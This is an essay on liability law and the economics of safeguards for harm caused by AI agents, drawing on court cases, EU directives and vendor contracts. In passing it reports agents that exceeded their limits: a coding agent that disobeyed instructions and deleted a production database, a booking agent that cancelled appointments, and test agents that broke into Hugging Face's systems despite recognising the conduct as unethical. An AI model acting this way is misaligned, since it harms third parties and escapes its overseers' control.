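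For a harm of fixed size, a cap works like a lower s. A $300,000 limit on a $1,000,000 harm gives s = 0.3. But Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that the two differ when safeguards make an accident smaller instead of rarer. Suppose a backup system would halve the harm to $500,000. A firm that pays 30% of any harm it causes would then owe $150,000 instead of $300,000, but a firm with a $300,000 cap would still owe $300,000, so the backups would save it nothing. The same problem applies to delayed deletion, which would have saved PocketOS's data, and to limits on how many records an agent can change at once.

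### Firms that cannot pay

A firm's assets limit what it can pay in damages, even if no contract caps its liability. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it has too little to pay for the harm it may cause. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, since that is all it can lose. In the worked example, a firm with $300,000 behaves like one with s = 0.3, and a firm with $200,000 or less spends nothing on safeguards.

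The problem can affect big companies too if the possible harm is big enough, and Miceli and Segerson note that firms may arrange their corporate structures to keep assets out of victims' reach. But it should matter most for small firms whose software reaches many people. An agent lets a company with a handful of staff manage bookings or payments for thousands, so the harm the company can do may grow much faster than its assets. One proposed remedy is to require such firms to buy insurance.

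The causes of a low s can overlap, so their effects do not simply multiply. If victims of a $1,000,000 harm would claim only $300,000, a firm with $300,000 can pay every claim, and its lack of further assets does not reduce s any further. Stronger rights to compensation would therefore help less than they seem to, because a poor enough firm would run out of money before paying the additional claims.

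Having few assets can also lead a firm to spend more on safeguards, as Beard (1990) showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*. Shavell had treated care as effort, such as a driver's attention, which doesn't reduce the injurer's assets. But a firm usually buys safeguards with money, and victims can't claim money it has already spent on testing. Miceli and Segerson explain that if an accident would bankrupt the firm anyway, a dollar spent on safeguards costs the firm a dollar only if no accident happens. The expected cost of that dollar is therefore 1 − p(x) dollars, where p(x) is the probability of an accident when the firm spends x on safeguards. This discount can be large enough to make the firm spend too much.

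The discount is small for rare accidents. With a 50% risk, a dollar of safeguards costs the firm 50 cents, but with a 5% risk it costs 95 cents. In the worked example, the discount raises spending by a firm with $300,000 in assets from about $8,100 to about $8,800. Only firms with assets between about $1.01 million and $1.03 million overspend, and by less than $400. Beard's point is correct, but the effect adds little protection for the third parties of a poorly funded firm.

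It also applies only to some safeguards. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?*, find that an insolvent injurer may spend more on making accidents rarer and less on other safeguards. This fits the problem with caps, because a firm that an accident would ruin anyway wants to avoid the accident but gains nothing from making it less harmful to others.

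### What customers can do without a court

Besides the law, customers can give the firm a reason to care about other people's losses by leaving, complaining or refusing to pay full price. Suppose all the victims in the worked example are customers who know exactly how risky the firm's agent is. They expect to recover only 30% of any loss, so they insist on a discount equal to the other 70% of their expected loss. The firm now pays 30% through compensation and 70% through lower prices. Its total expected cost becomes x + p(x)H, and it spends the full $32,200 on safeguards even though the law is as weak as before.

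Weak liability may not always lead to weak safeguards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the economic literature and finds that liability matters less for harm to customers ("product accidents") than for harm to outsiders ("non-product accidents"), because market pressure can partly or fully replace liability in protecting customers. In some studies, making firms pay more had little or no effect on product safety.

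The argument holds only if customers can tell a careful firm from a careless one. If patients know only that booking agents fail at one clinic in twenty, they will want the same discount from every clinic, and a clinic that spends more on safeguards will gain nothing from it. Trout reports that care tends to fall further below the best level as safety becomes harder for customers to see. A good reputation can make up for what customers can't see, but less well in markets with many similar firms.

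Most people who deal with an AI agent can see very little of it. The drivers at the rental counters did not know that PocketOS existed, let alone that it used a coding agent. They could switch to another rental company, and the rental companies could leave PocketOS, so PocketOS may have faced some pressure. But each step requires somebody to know what went wrong and to have an alternative. If the bakery changes hauliers, the original haulier loses business because of the clinic's mistake, and may then spend more on its own safeguards even though they were not the problem.

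Bystanders have even less power, since they have no business to withdraw. A firm can advertise that its agent won't lose customers' data, but it will win few sales by promising that the agent won't bother third parties. Trout gives liability a critical role in non-product accidents, with pollution as the model case. One of Trout's AI examples, still hypothetical in 2025, is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The attack on Hugging Face came uncomfortably close to that. Competition can further discourage spending on safeguards when safety research is expensive and rivals can copy the results, or when the money would earn more elsewhere.

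Bystanders can still complain, and some have a large audience. Hugging Face embarrassed OpenAI without suing it. Customers may also treat harm to a stranger as a warning about what could happen to them. Both effects depend on the victim knowing whom to blame and on other people listening. The florist would reach far fewer people than Hugging Face, which had the attention of the whole industry.

One agent failure often harms both customers and bystanders, and market pressure from the customers alone can help a lot. Suppose half of the $1,000,000 harm falls on customers who see the risk clearly and half on bystanders, and the law makes the firm pay 30% in both cases. The customers demand a discount that covers the rest of their half, so the firm behaves as if it bore 65% of the harm (s = 0.65). It spends about $23,600 on safeguards, and the total cost is about $54,300, only $2,100 above the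 best possible. If the customers can't see the risk, the firm spends only $8,100 on safeguards. The strength of the market argument therefore depends on how much customers know, which will differ between industries.

### Do firms undervalue checking?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar argument about AI agents in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that agents are making work cheap while checking it still takes scarce human time, and that the market "systematically undervalues" this checking, which they call verification. Verification costs most where mistakes take years to appear. A firm pays for it only up to a budget, which shrinks when harms are spread thinly or the law is weak.

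In their formal argument, many firms each choose how much to spend on checking, and each bears only a fraction of the social cost when things go wrong. This fraction, written as theta, plays the same role as s. When theta is below 1, firms check too little, and as it approaches zero, they stop checking altogether. The firm in the worked example stops much earlier, at s = 0.2, but only because of the curve chosen for that example.

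Catalini and colleagues argue that when one firm learns how to catch an agent's errors, others can use its tools and lessons. The firm bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so even a firm that paid for all the harm it caused might do too little of this work. For instance, all the clinics that buy the same scheduling product would gain if one of them discovered what happens when the "confirmed" field goes blank.

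Careful firms are likely to lose out to careless ones, because buyers can't tell well-checked work from unchecked work and won't pay extra for checking. But buyers would probably pay more for work that comes with credible proof of how it was done. If such proof becomes cheap and common, the market would correct part of the problem, at least for buyers.

The word "systematically" is stronger than the argument supports. The result follows directly from assuming that firms bear only part of the cost, and Catalini and colleagues sketch it briefly, leaving a full treatment for a later version. The argument is a good reason to expect underspending wherever s is low, but it cannot show how low s is for a particular clinic or software company, or how much customers make up for it.

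### When firms spend too much

Firms can also spend too much on safeguards. This happens most simply when s exceeds 1, for example because a court awards punitive damages or a scandal costs the firm more in lost business than the accident cost its victims. With s = 1.5, the firm in the worked example spends about $40,300 on safeguards, and the total cost is about $53,600. That is only $1,400 above the minimum, compared with $6,100 above it when s = 0.5. However, the firm with s = 1.5 expects to pay about $60,300 in all, so it would give up an agent worth $55,000 to it, even though society would gain from the agent's use.

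Miceli and Segerson show that having to pay its own lawyers also makes a firm take more care. If the firm with s = 0.3 expected an accident to cost it another $100,000 in legal fees, it would increase its spending on safeguards from $8,100 to about $13,900, still less than half the best amount.

Fear of bankruptcy can have a stronger effect. Trout describes work by Evans and Gilpatric, who note that the owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its present assets. If a lawsuit is the most likely cause of bankruptcy, the firm may take more care than society would want. If poor sales are the greater danger, it may take even less care than its limited assets would suggest, because spending on safeguards brings bankruptcy closer. This is probably the case for a start-up racing to find customers before its money runs out.

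Competition for customers can also lead to overspending. Trout reports that firms selling close substitutes may try to take each other's customers by adding safety features that cost more than they are worth. But customers reward only the safeguards they can see. A clinic competing for patients might pay for a safety certificate and a confirmation call before every appointment, yet never check whether the phone number in its messages belongs to a florist.

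## What can the injured person recover in court?

Courts strongly influence s, the share of harm that a firm pays. Whether a victim has a claim depends mostly on their relationship with the firm and the kind of loss they suffered.

### A customer and a chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to the site's chatbot, passengers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already flown. In fact, Air Canada's policy excluded claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price, and Air Canada later refused to refund the difference.

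Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online, usually without lawyers. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and found the argument remarkable (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is the tribunal's paraphrase.

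The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site. Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that harms someone who reasonably relies on it. The tribunal saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

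Moffatt had lost only money but could still recover it because the airline owed its own customer a duty of care. The case was also easy to prove, since a screenshot of the chatbot's answer was enough. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt did not have to supply any.

Schneier sees the case as a potential precedent for a duty of care over how a company's chatbots perform, but the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. C$812 also matters little to an airline unless other passengers who got the same wrong answer claim too, and nobody has established how many there were.

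Customers of a firm that uses an AI agent often have an even simpler claim, for breach of contract. A paying patient whose appointment the clinic's agent cancelled need not show that anyone made a false statement, because the clinic agreed to see the patient and did not. Damages normally cover financial loss, although the firm's terms may cap or exclude them. The haulage company also has a contract with the clinic, so the limits on negligence claims matter most to people who have no contract with the firm.

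### People whom software screens

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to handle job applications. All of them turned him down, one less than an hour after he applied in the middle of the night. Mobley is Black, is over 40 and has anxiety and depression. In 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools put people like him at a disadvantage. Job applicants, like an employer's customers, have little say in its choice of software.

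Workday objected that the discrimination laws apply to employers and that it was not the applicants' employer. Judge Rita Lin let the claims go ahead, holding that the complaint adequately described Workday as an agent of the employers, which was enough to bring it within the legal definition of "employer" (Maynard Nexsen, *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*). "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf, and it refers to the company, not its software. If the theory succeeds, a vendor that takes over part of an employer's hiring will also take on some of the employer's legal duties.

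Mobley does not have to show that anybody meant to discriminate, because he relies on disparate impact, a rule against practices that disadvantage a protected group without sufficient reason. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law gives this protection to employees but not to applicants, as two federal appeals courts have held. Judge Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point before trial, according to Law360's running case record, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* concludes that a widely discussed order of 6 March 2026, on Workday's motion to dismiss parts of the complaint, changed little.

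The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed a collective action on the age claim, which other applicants can join by signing up. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, her main reason was that all the applicants raise the same question, whether the system disadvantages people over 40, and the same evidence could settle it for everyone, however much weight each employer gave to the software's recommendations.

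More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse the plaintiffs' proposed wider classes, which would also cover race, sex and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday describes itself as a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and argues that most of the 15,000 have no evidence that its AI ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the tools discriminate, nearly four years after Mobley sued.

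Workday's point about evidence is serious, but it also shows how hard it is to bring such a claim. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, while the employer and its vendor control the records that would show whether a tool was switched on. Few applicants will bring a claim if each has to prove this alone.

Workday also argues, less persuasively, that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that had not. But most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so a tool could considerably reduce older applicants' chances and still produce mostly those two outcomes. Detecting this would require comparing success rates by age, which the plaintiffs' expert did not do because the data from Workday included no ages.

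Workday's own bias tests might help, but in June 2026 the judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects them, Law360 reports. Privilege may encourage companies to test their tools, since the results cannot easily be used against them, but it also keeps some of the best evidence from the people the tools may have harmed.

### What a stranger has to prove

Mobley can rely on laws that protect job applicants. Most other third parties have to sue for negligence and prove that the firm owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused them a foreseeable loss.

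A duty of care is rarely hard to establish when the harm is physical. If a hospital's agent orders the wrong drug and a patient falls ill, the hospital can hardly deny that it owed the patient a duty of care. Most strangers' claims for purely financial loss fail for lack of such a duty.

To prove breach, the victim must show that the firm was less careful than it should have been. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) describes the Learned Hand test, under which a firm is liable only if prevention would have cost less than the expected harm. The firm in the worked example with s = 0.3 fails this test because it spends $8,100 on safeguards when another $24,100 would have reduced the expected harm by $46,700.

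But a victim does not have these numbers. Herbosch points out that an error may come from poor development or from the imperfection of a good system, and that outsiders struggle to tell which. The law professor Ryan Calo adds, in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that standards of reasonable safety practice for AI are still emerging. A victim will often find it easier to challenge a decision that a person made about the agent than to challenge the model. For example, a victim does not need to understand language models to question the clinic's decision to let its booking agent delete referral notes.

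Courts can also infer carelessness from the accident itself. Another law professor, Anat Lior, tells Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably find fault without examining the car's data. Careful drivers don't usually run red lights, so the inference is strong. It is weaker when an agent misreads an ambiguous record, because even a well-tested agent sometimes does that. If the agent repeated the mistake 400 times and nothing stopped it, the inference becomes stronger again.

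A victim who proves carelessness can still lose on causation. Courts normally ask whether proper care would probably have prevented the accident. Suppose the firm in the worked example spends $20,000 on safeguards instead of $32,200, which raises the risk of an accident from 2% to 3.7%. If the accident then happens, the chance that the missing safeguards would have prevented it is (3.7 − 2) ÷ 3.7, or about 46%. Because that is less than half, the victim gets nothing. If the firm had spent only $8,100, the chance would be 70%, and the victim could recover the whole loss.

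A firm that knew this would stop spending on safeguards at about $18,300, where the chance falls to a half. It would save almost $14,000 and never pay a victim. Judges rarely have such statistics and look for evidence of what went wrong in the particular case, so a firm could not count on this result. But where there is little evidence, as will often be the case with an opaque system, a moderately careless firm can avoid paying.

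Herbosch suggests borrowing a solution from medical cases. If a doctor's mistake reduced a patient's chance of recovery, some courts award a fraction of the loss equal to the probability that the mistake caused it. In the example, a victim of the firm that spent $20,000 would recover 46% of the loss instead of nothing. If every victim claimed, the firm would on average pay for exactly the extra harm its missing safeguards caused, so it would spend the full $32,200. But courts would have to extend the doctrine a long way, and many do not accept it even in medical cases. Britain's highest court rejected it for a late cancer diagnosis in *Gregg v Scott* (2005).

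Foreseeability may be less of an obstacle than AI's unpredictability suggests. Courts usually ask whether the firm could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it happened. Anyone could predict that a booking agent free to write to 400 people might send them something wrong, even though nobody would have predicted that it would send a clinic's patients to a florist. Each well-known accident also makes the next one easier to foresee. After the PocketOS incident, a company that gives a coding agent access to live data can hardly claim that a deletion was unforeseeable.

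### When the only loss is money

In October 2015, a well at Aliso Canyon, a natural gas storage facility on the edge of Los Angeles, began to leak. Thousands of households moved out of the area during the leak, which lasted almost four months. Local businesses lost customers and sued the facility's owner, the Southern California Gas Company, for their lost income. They did not claim that the gas had injured anyone or damaged their property.

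In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court unanimously decided that the businesses could not recover this loss in negligence. The court accepted that such losses could be real and serious, but its main concern was that liability would have no sensible limit. If a restaurant could claim for lost diners, its suppliers could claim for the restaurant's lost orders, and the suppliers' staff for their lost shifts. The businesses had proposed including everyone trading within five miles of the site, but a shop just inside that line has no better claim than one just outside it.

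An economic argument also supports the rule. Families who left the neighbourhood still bought groceries somewhere, so other shops gained part of what the local shops lost. If the gas company had been made to pay for every lost sale, it would have paid for more harm than society suffered. The same applies to AI agents. If a driver cannot collect a car from one rental company and hires one from a competitor, the competitor gains the fee that the first company loses. Nobody gains from the driver's wasted morning, so H in the worked example should include the morning but not all of the lost fee.

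The rule has exceptions. California courts, like English ones, allow a claim for financial loss if the parties have a special relationship. In the leading example, *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), a contractor took too long to renovate an airport restaurant. The airport's owner, not the restaurant, had hired the contractor, but the court allowed the restaurant to sue for lost profits because the work was intended to affect it specifically. This exception did not cover the businesses near the gas company's well, because the company had done nothing intended for their benefit.

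If California law applied, a driver left without a rental car by PocketOS's deletion would have a weaker claim than the restaurant but a stronger one than the shops near Aliso Canyon, and would probably lose. The driver's lawyer would stress that PocketOS kept the booking for this particular driver, under the driver's name. The bookings database also lists everyone directly affected, which answers the worry about where liability would stop. PocketOS would reply that it worked for the rental companies and did nothing specifically for this driver, who was one of many people using their services.

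The driver would do better to sue the rental company, which promised a car and did not provide one. A court might award the extra cost of hiring another car, though probably nothing for the wasted morning. The rental company could then try to recover its own loss from PocketOS under their contract. Successive claims can pass the loss back to the firm that used the agent, but someone has to bring each claim, and each contract may limit the amount. The bakery can likewise claim against its haulier, but the florist has no contract to sue on.

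### False statements

People who have lost only money or reputation can sue under laws that protect interests other than bodies and property. Defamation law is the clearest example. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. According to Schneier, Google argued that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as Google's own statements and a product of its business.

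The Canadian tribunal had similarly concluded that Moffatt did not have to double-check the chatbot. The argument that users should check is even weaker when the false statement is about someone else, because that person cannot make every reader look up the truth. Schneier gives the example of Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler whom Google's AI summary wrongly identified as a sex offender. MacIsaac's lawsuit in Ontario was still in progress when Schneier wrote in June.

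Schneier multiplies an error rate of about 10% by more than five trillion searches a year to estimate that Google could produce 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The true figure must be lower, because this assumes that every search produces a summary, and most errors harm nobody. Even so, if a tiny fraction of the errors led to claims, there would be a great many claims. Schneier accepts that the ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews if it stands, but thinks that forcing Google to make such errors extremely rare would be a good result. Although a search summary is not an AI agent, a firm that is responsible for what its software writes on a search page will find it hard to deny responsibility for what an agent writes in an email.

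### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

Computer crime laws also protect people who have lost only time and money. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act lets a computer's owner sue an intruder for losses, including the cost of checking whether the intruder altered anything. Hugging Face had such costs but has not sued.

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, filed a complaint against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's view that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff,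 was not acting.

LASST does not own the computers that the agents entered, so it cannot sue directly under the computer crime statute as Hugging Face could. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a private plaintiff to seek a court order against unlawful business practices, but not damages. LASST alleges that the break-in was such a practice. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, notes a second argument, that making others bear the harm of unsafe decisions is itself an unfair practice.

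LASST asks for an order forbidding OpenAI to knowingly access other people's computers without permission, directly or through AI agents. LASST also wants changes to what it calls unsafe development practices, according to *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* (Ordonez and Zahn, 2026). OpenAI replied that the Hugging Face incident was serious and that it had taken action in response, but called the lawsuit "completely without merit". By early December 2026 nobody had reported a ruling.

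The first of the case's two weak points is standing, the requirement that a plaintiff has suffered harm of its own. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours explaining the incident to regulators and the public instead of doing other work. LASST may well pass this test, even though the harm sounds slight, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna on a similar basis.

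The other is knowledge, because the computer crime statute applies only to someone who acts "knowingly". OpenAI did not know at first that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers knew or deliberately avoided knowing. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint alleges that OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and that in July it restarted its tests two days after shutting down a tool that the agents had taken over. The complaint also cites the agents' written reasoning, in which some described their conduct as out of scope and unethical. It is an open question whether a company can "know" something because its software produced text about it.

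LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It would rule out an argument like Air Canada's. But the plaintiff must still prove its case, which for LASST includes showing knowledge, and a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

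Even if LASST wins, nobody who replaced a token or lost an account will receive anything. A court order could still lead OpenAI to isolate its tests better. State attorneys general have stronger powers than a nonprofit, and Axios reports that more than a dozen of them have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still govern older ones. The new directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so a victim has to prove only the defect, the damage and the link between them.

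The new version expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

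The directive makes these claims easier to prove. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that what is to be presumed is likely. These presumptions help with the problems that Herbosch identifies in negligence claims.

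Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death and physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Compensation includes financial losses that result from the listed kinds of damage, such as wages lost through an injury. The directive does not allow claims for purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, although other laws may.

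If the clinic were in the EU, the patient with the infected wound could claim from the scheduling-software company, provided the blank field counted as a defect that made the product unsafe. The model provider might also be liable as the maker of a defective component. The clinic would usually not be liable, because the directive is aimed at businesses that make and supply products, not those that only use them. The haulage company and the bakery could not claim because they are companies. The florist could not claim either, even as a sole trader, because the florist lost only money. The loss of the referral notes would not count because they were professional data.

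A person whose home computer assistant deleted years of family photographs would be in a much better position. The old directive did not mention data and excluded property damage below €500, a threshold the new one removes. In future, people in the EU who lose private files this way may have a claim, at least if a court can measure the files' value.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people whom the Product Liability Directive does not. It would have applied to fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals, for any kind of loss that national law recognises. If the victim proved fault, courts would in certain cases have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The directive would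 have helped the bakery and the florist only in countries whose law allows claims for purely financial loss.

### Is the existing law enough?

Herbosch thinks that existing law can handle AI agents with a few adjustments, and that people who call for an entirely new system exaggerate how unusual AI is. On this view, today's agents resemble ordinary products. Their developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, and courts already know how to judge such choices. Businesses that use an agent despite knowing its risks can be liable for negligence.

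American product liability law distinguishes two kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw introduced in production, and the maker is strictly liable for it. For a design defect, the maker generally pays only if it could reasonably have made the product safer. Harmful AI outputs mostly result from training, which courts are likely to treat as design. One of Herbosch's proposed adjustments is to treat bad training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for it.

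The comparison is somewhat strained because a typical manufacturing defect affects one item, such as a cracked bottle in a batch of good ones, while bad training data affects every copy of a model. Courts would in effect be choosing strict liability under a familiar name. Calo expects courts to be reluctant to impose strict liability on AI makers if judges regard AI as socially useful, but adds that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

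Schneier argues instead that agency law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. American agency law currently treats a computer program as a tool, not an agent. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, however carefully it hired and supervised them. If the same rule covered AI agents, a patient would not have to show that the clinic had tested its booking agent badly. It would be enough to show that a careful receptionist would not have treated a blank field as a refusal and deleted the notes.

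This would spare victims from having to examine the model, and it would stop firms from escaping liability by replacing staff with software, which is Schneier's main concern. But courts would need a standard for work that no human does at the same speed or scale. Firms would also argue about whether an agent had gone beyond its task, because employers are not usually liable when an employee does something unrelated to the job. PocketOS's agent disobeyed its instructions, but it was trying to do its assigned work. A court would probably hold an employer liable for an employee who did the same.

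Some people would go further and make AI agents legal persons. By itself, this would probably make victims worse off. An agent that owns nothing cannot pay damages, so a right to sue it is worthless unless the law also requires somebody to fund or insure it. If the agent's liability replaced the firm's, firms would gain the defence that Air Canada failed to establish.

Critics of the existing law are right that victims can struggle to prove their claims. Herbosch concedes that without presumptions or similar help with proof, victims will often bear the loss themselves. The European directive gives some of that help to people with physical injuries, damaged property or lost private data.

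None of these adjustments would help the florist much. A clinic whose human receptionist carelessly gave out the wrong number would probably owe the florist nothing either. This gap is much older than AI, and judges have kept it deliberately. Under the law as of early December 2026, victims could expect roughly the following.

| Who suffers | Type of loss | Likely recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Customer misled by a firm's chatbot | Money | Good prospects, as in Moffatt's case, but often for small sums |
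| Patient harmed by a cancelled appointment | Physical injury and lost wages | Full in principle, if the patient can prove fault; from 9 December 2026, no need to prove fault against makers of newly marketed software in the EU |
| Job applicant rejected after AI screening | Lost chance of a job | Possible under discrimination law, but Mobley's case is undecided |
| Driver left without a rental car | Money and time | Some money from the rental company, probably nothing from the firm that used the agent |
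| Owner of a computer that an agent broke into | Cost of investigation and repair | Possible under computer crime law, if the owner can prove knowledge |
| Person described falsely in an AI summary | Reputation | Possible, as the German ruling against Google suggests |
| Private user whose files an agent deleted | Data | Possible in the EU under the new directive, uncertain elsewhere |
| Florist who received the clinic's calls | Money | Usually nothing |

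## How do contracts and indemnities shift the loss?

Even when an injured customer wins in full against the firm that used the agent, that firm may not bear the whole cost. Its contract with the agent's seller determines how much it can recover from the seller. Its contract with the customer may also have limited the damages the customer could claim.

Four kinds of clause matter most. A warranty is a promise about the quality of a product, and a warranty disclaimer withdraws that promise, typically by stating that the product is sold "as is". An exclusion of indirect loss prevents one party from claiming certain categories of damage, such as lost profits, from the other. A liability cap sets a maximum for the claims that remain, often the fees from some recent period. An indemnity is one party's promise to cover the other's losses or legal claims. The clinic would have an indemnity if its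 scheduling-software company had agreed to pay whatever the clinic owed patients because of a faulty update.

### What the suppliers promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as posted in late November 2026, provide the company's models to business customers "as is", with no promise that the output is accurate or free of errors. Neither side owes the other for indirect losses, which under the contract include lost profits, lost business and lost data. Damages for any other claim cannot exceed the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. These limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent and could have foreseen the damage. The customer has to judge where a person should review the output before anyone uses it.

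The May 2025 version of OpenAI's main business contract is slightly more generous. OpenAI warrants that its services will broadly match their documentation. It excludes indirect losses and caps its liability at 12 months' fees, but neither limit applies if OpenAI was grossly negligent. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, captured a version dated 1 January 2026 that still excluded indirect losses, and the site's machine-written summary gives the same cap.

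OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state in a section on agents that "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Customers must also give agents clear instructions and suitable limits, review what the agents do, and take responsibility for anything the agents buy.

Anysphere makes Cursor, the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database and is now called Grok Build. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, as of the start of September 2026, a customer who lets the agent run code without approving it first assumes all the risks, including data loss and system outages. The customer alone is responsible for safeguards, testing and monitoring. Anysphere caps its liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Under terms like these, a small company in PocketOS's position paying $200 a month could recover at most $1,200 from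 the agent's maker.

Customers have even less protection when they use beta services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for these to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, and OpenAI accepts no liability for its own. AI companies often release new agent features as betas or previews, before anyone has much experience of how they fail.

### Copyright claims and agents' mistakes

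In its Copilot commitment, Microsoft (2023) promised to defend paying business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any judgment or settlement. The promise also covers some other intellectual property claims, such as patent and trade secret claims. It does not cover claims unrelated to intellectual property, such as defamation.

Microsoft's 2023 promise left out custom-built Copilots. Microsoft later extended it to Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom agents, for customers who take certain precautions. According to SAMexpert, a Microsoft licensing consultancy, Microsoft removed a sentence confirming the extension from one set of terms in June 2026 but did not withdraw the cover. The commitment is still limited to intellectual property.

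Anthropic and OpenAI also indemnify their business customers only against intellectual property claims, as does Anysphere for organisations that sign its *Master Services Agreement*. These organisations also get a warranty that the software will perform substantially as its documentation describes. If the documentation stated that the agent would ask before deleting anything, and the agent didn't ask, the customer might have a claim. But the agreement repeats the clause about code that runs without approval and extends the warranty disclaimers to the companies that supply the AI models.

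None of these indemnities covers an agent's mistaken action. If one of these companies had supplied the clinic's agent, its indemnity would have covered the clinic against a claim that the agent's messages infringed someone's copyright, but not against claims from the 400 patients whose appointments the agent cancelled.

The difference has a reasonable explanation. The model provider chose the training data, which the customer cannot inspect, so the provider can better manage the copyright risk. The damage an agent can do depends much more on the customer. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial business. A supplier that charges both customers the same price would struggle to offer them the same indemnity.

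Suppliers sometimes cover more than intellectual property. In a contract filed with its 2025 share-offering documents, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, also indemnifies a customer against claims over security incidents and privacy breaches. The cover for security incidents is reduced to the extent the customer caused them. This indemnity would not pay for cancelled appointments either, but it shows that a supplier can agree to cover failures in its operations.

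Copyright indemnities suggest how a vendor could cover agents' mistakes without encouraging customers to be careless. Microsoft requires customers to use its content filters, and OpenAI withdraws its protection from those who disable or ignore relevant safety features. A vendor could likewise pay for wrongful deletions only if the customer had kept backups and required a person to approve large changes.

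### Following a million-dollar loss

Suppose the failure in the worked example happens, and the whole $1,000,000 loss falls on one downstream customer. The deploying firm owes the customer the full amount. The agent's vendor was at fault, but its contract with the firm caps its liability at 12 months of fees, or $60,000. The firm recovers that $60,000 from the vendor and bears the other $940,000 itself.

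The firm may not recover even the $60,000. It first has to show that the vendor broke a promise or a legal duty, which is difficult if it bought the agent "as is". The vendor can then argue that compensation paid to somebody else is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes. Whether that argument works depends on the contract's wording and on the court. If it does, the firm bears the whole $1,000,000.

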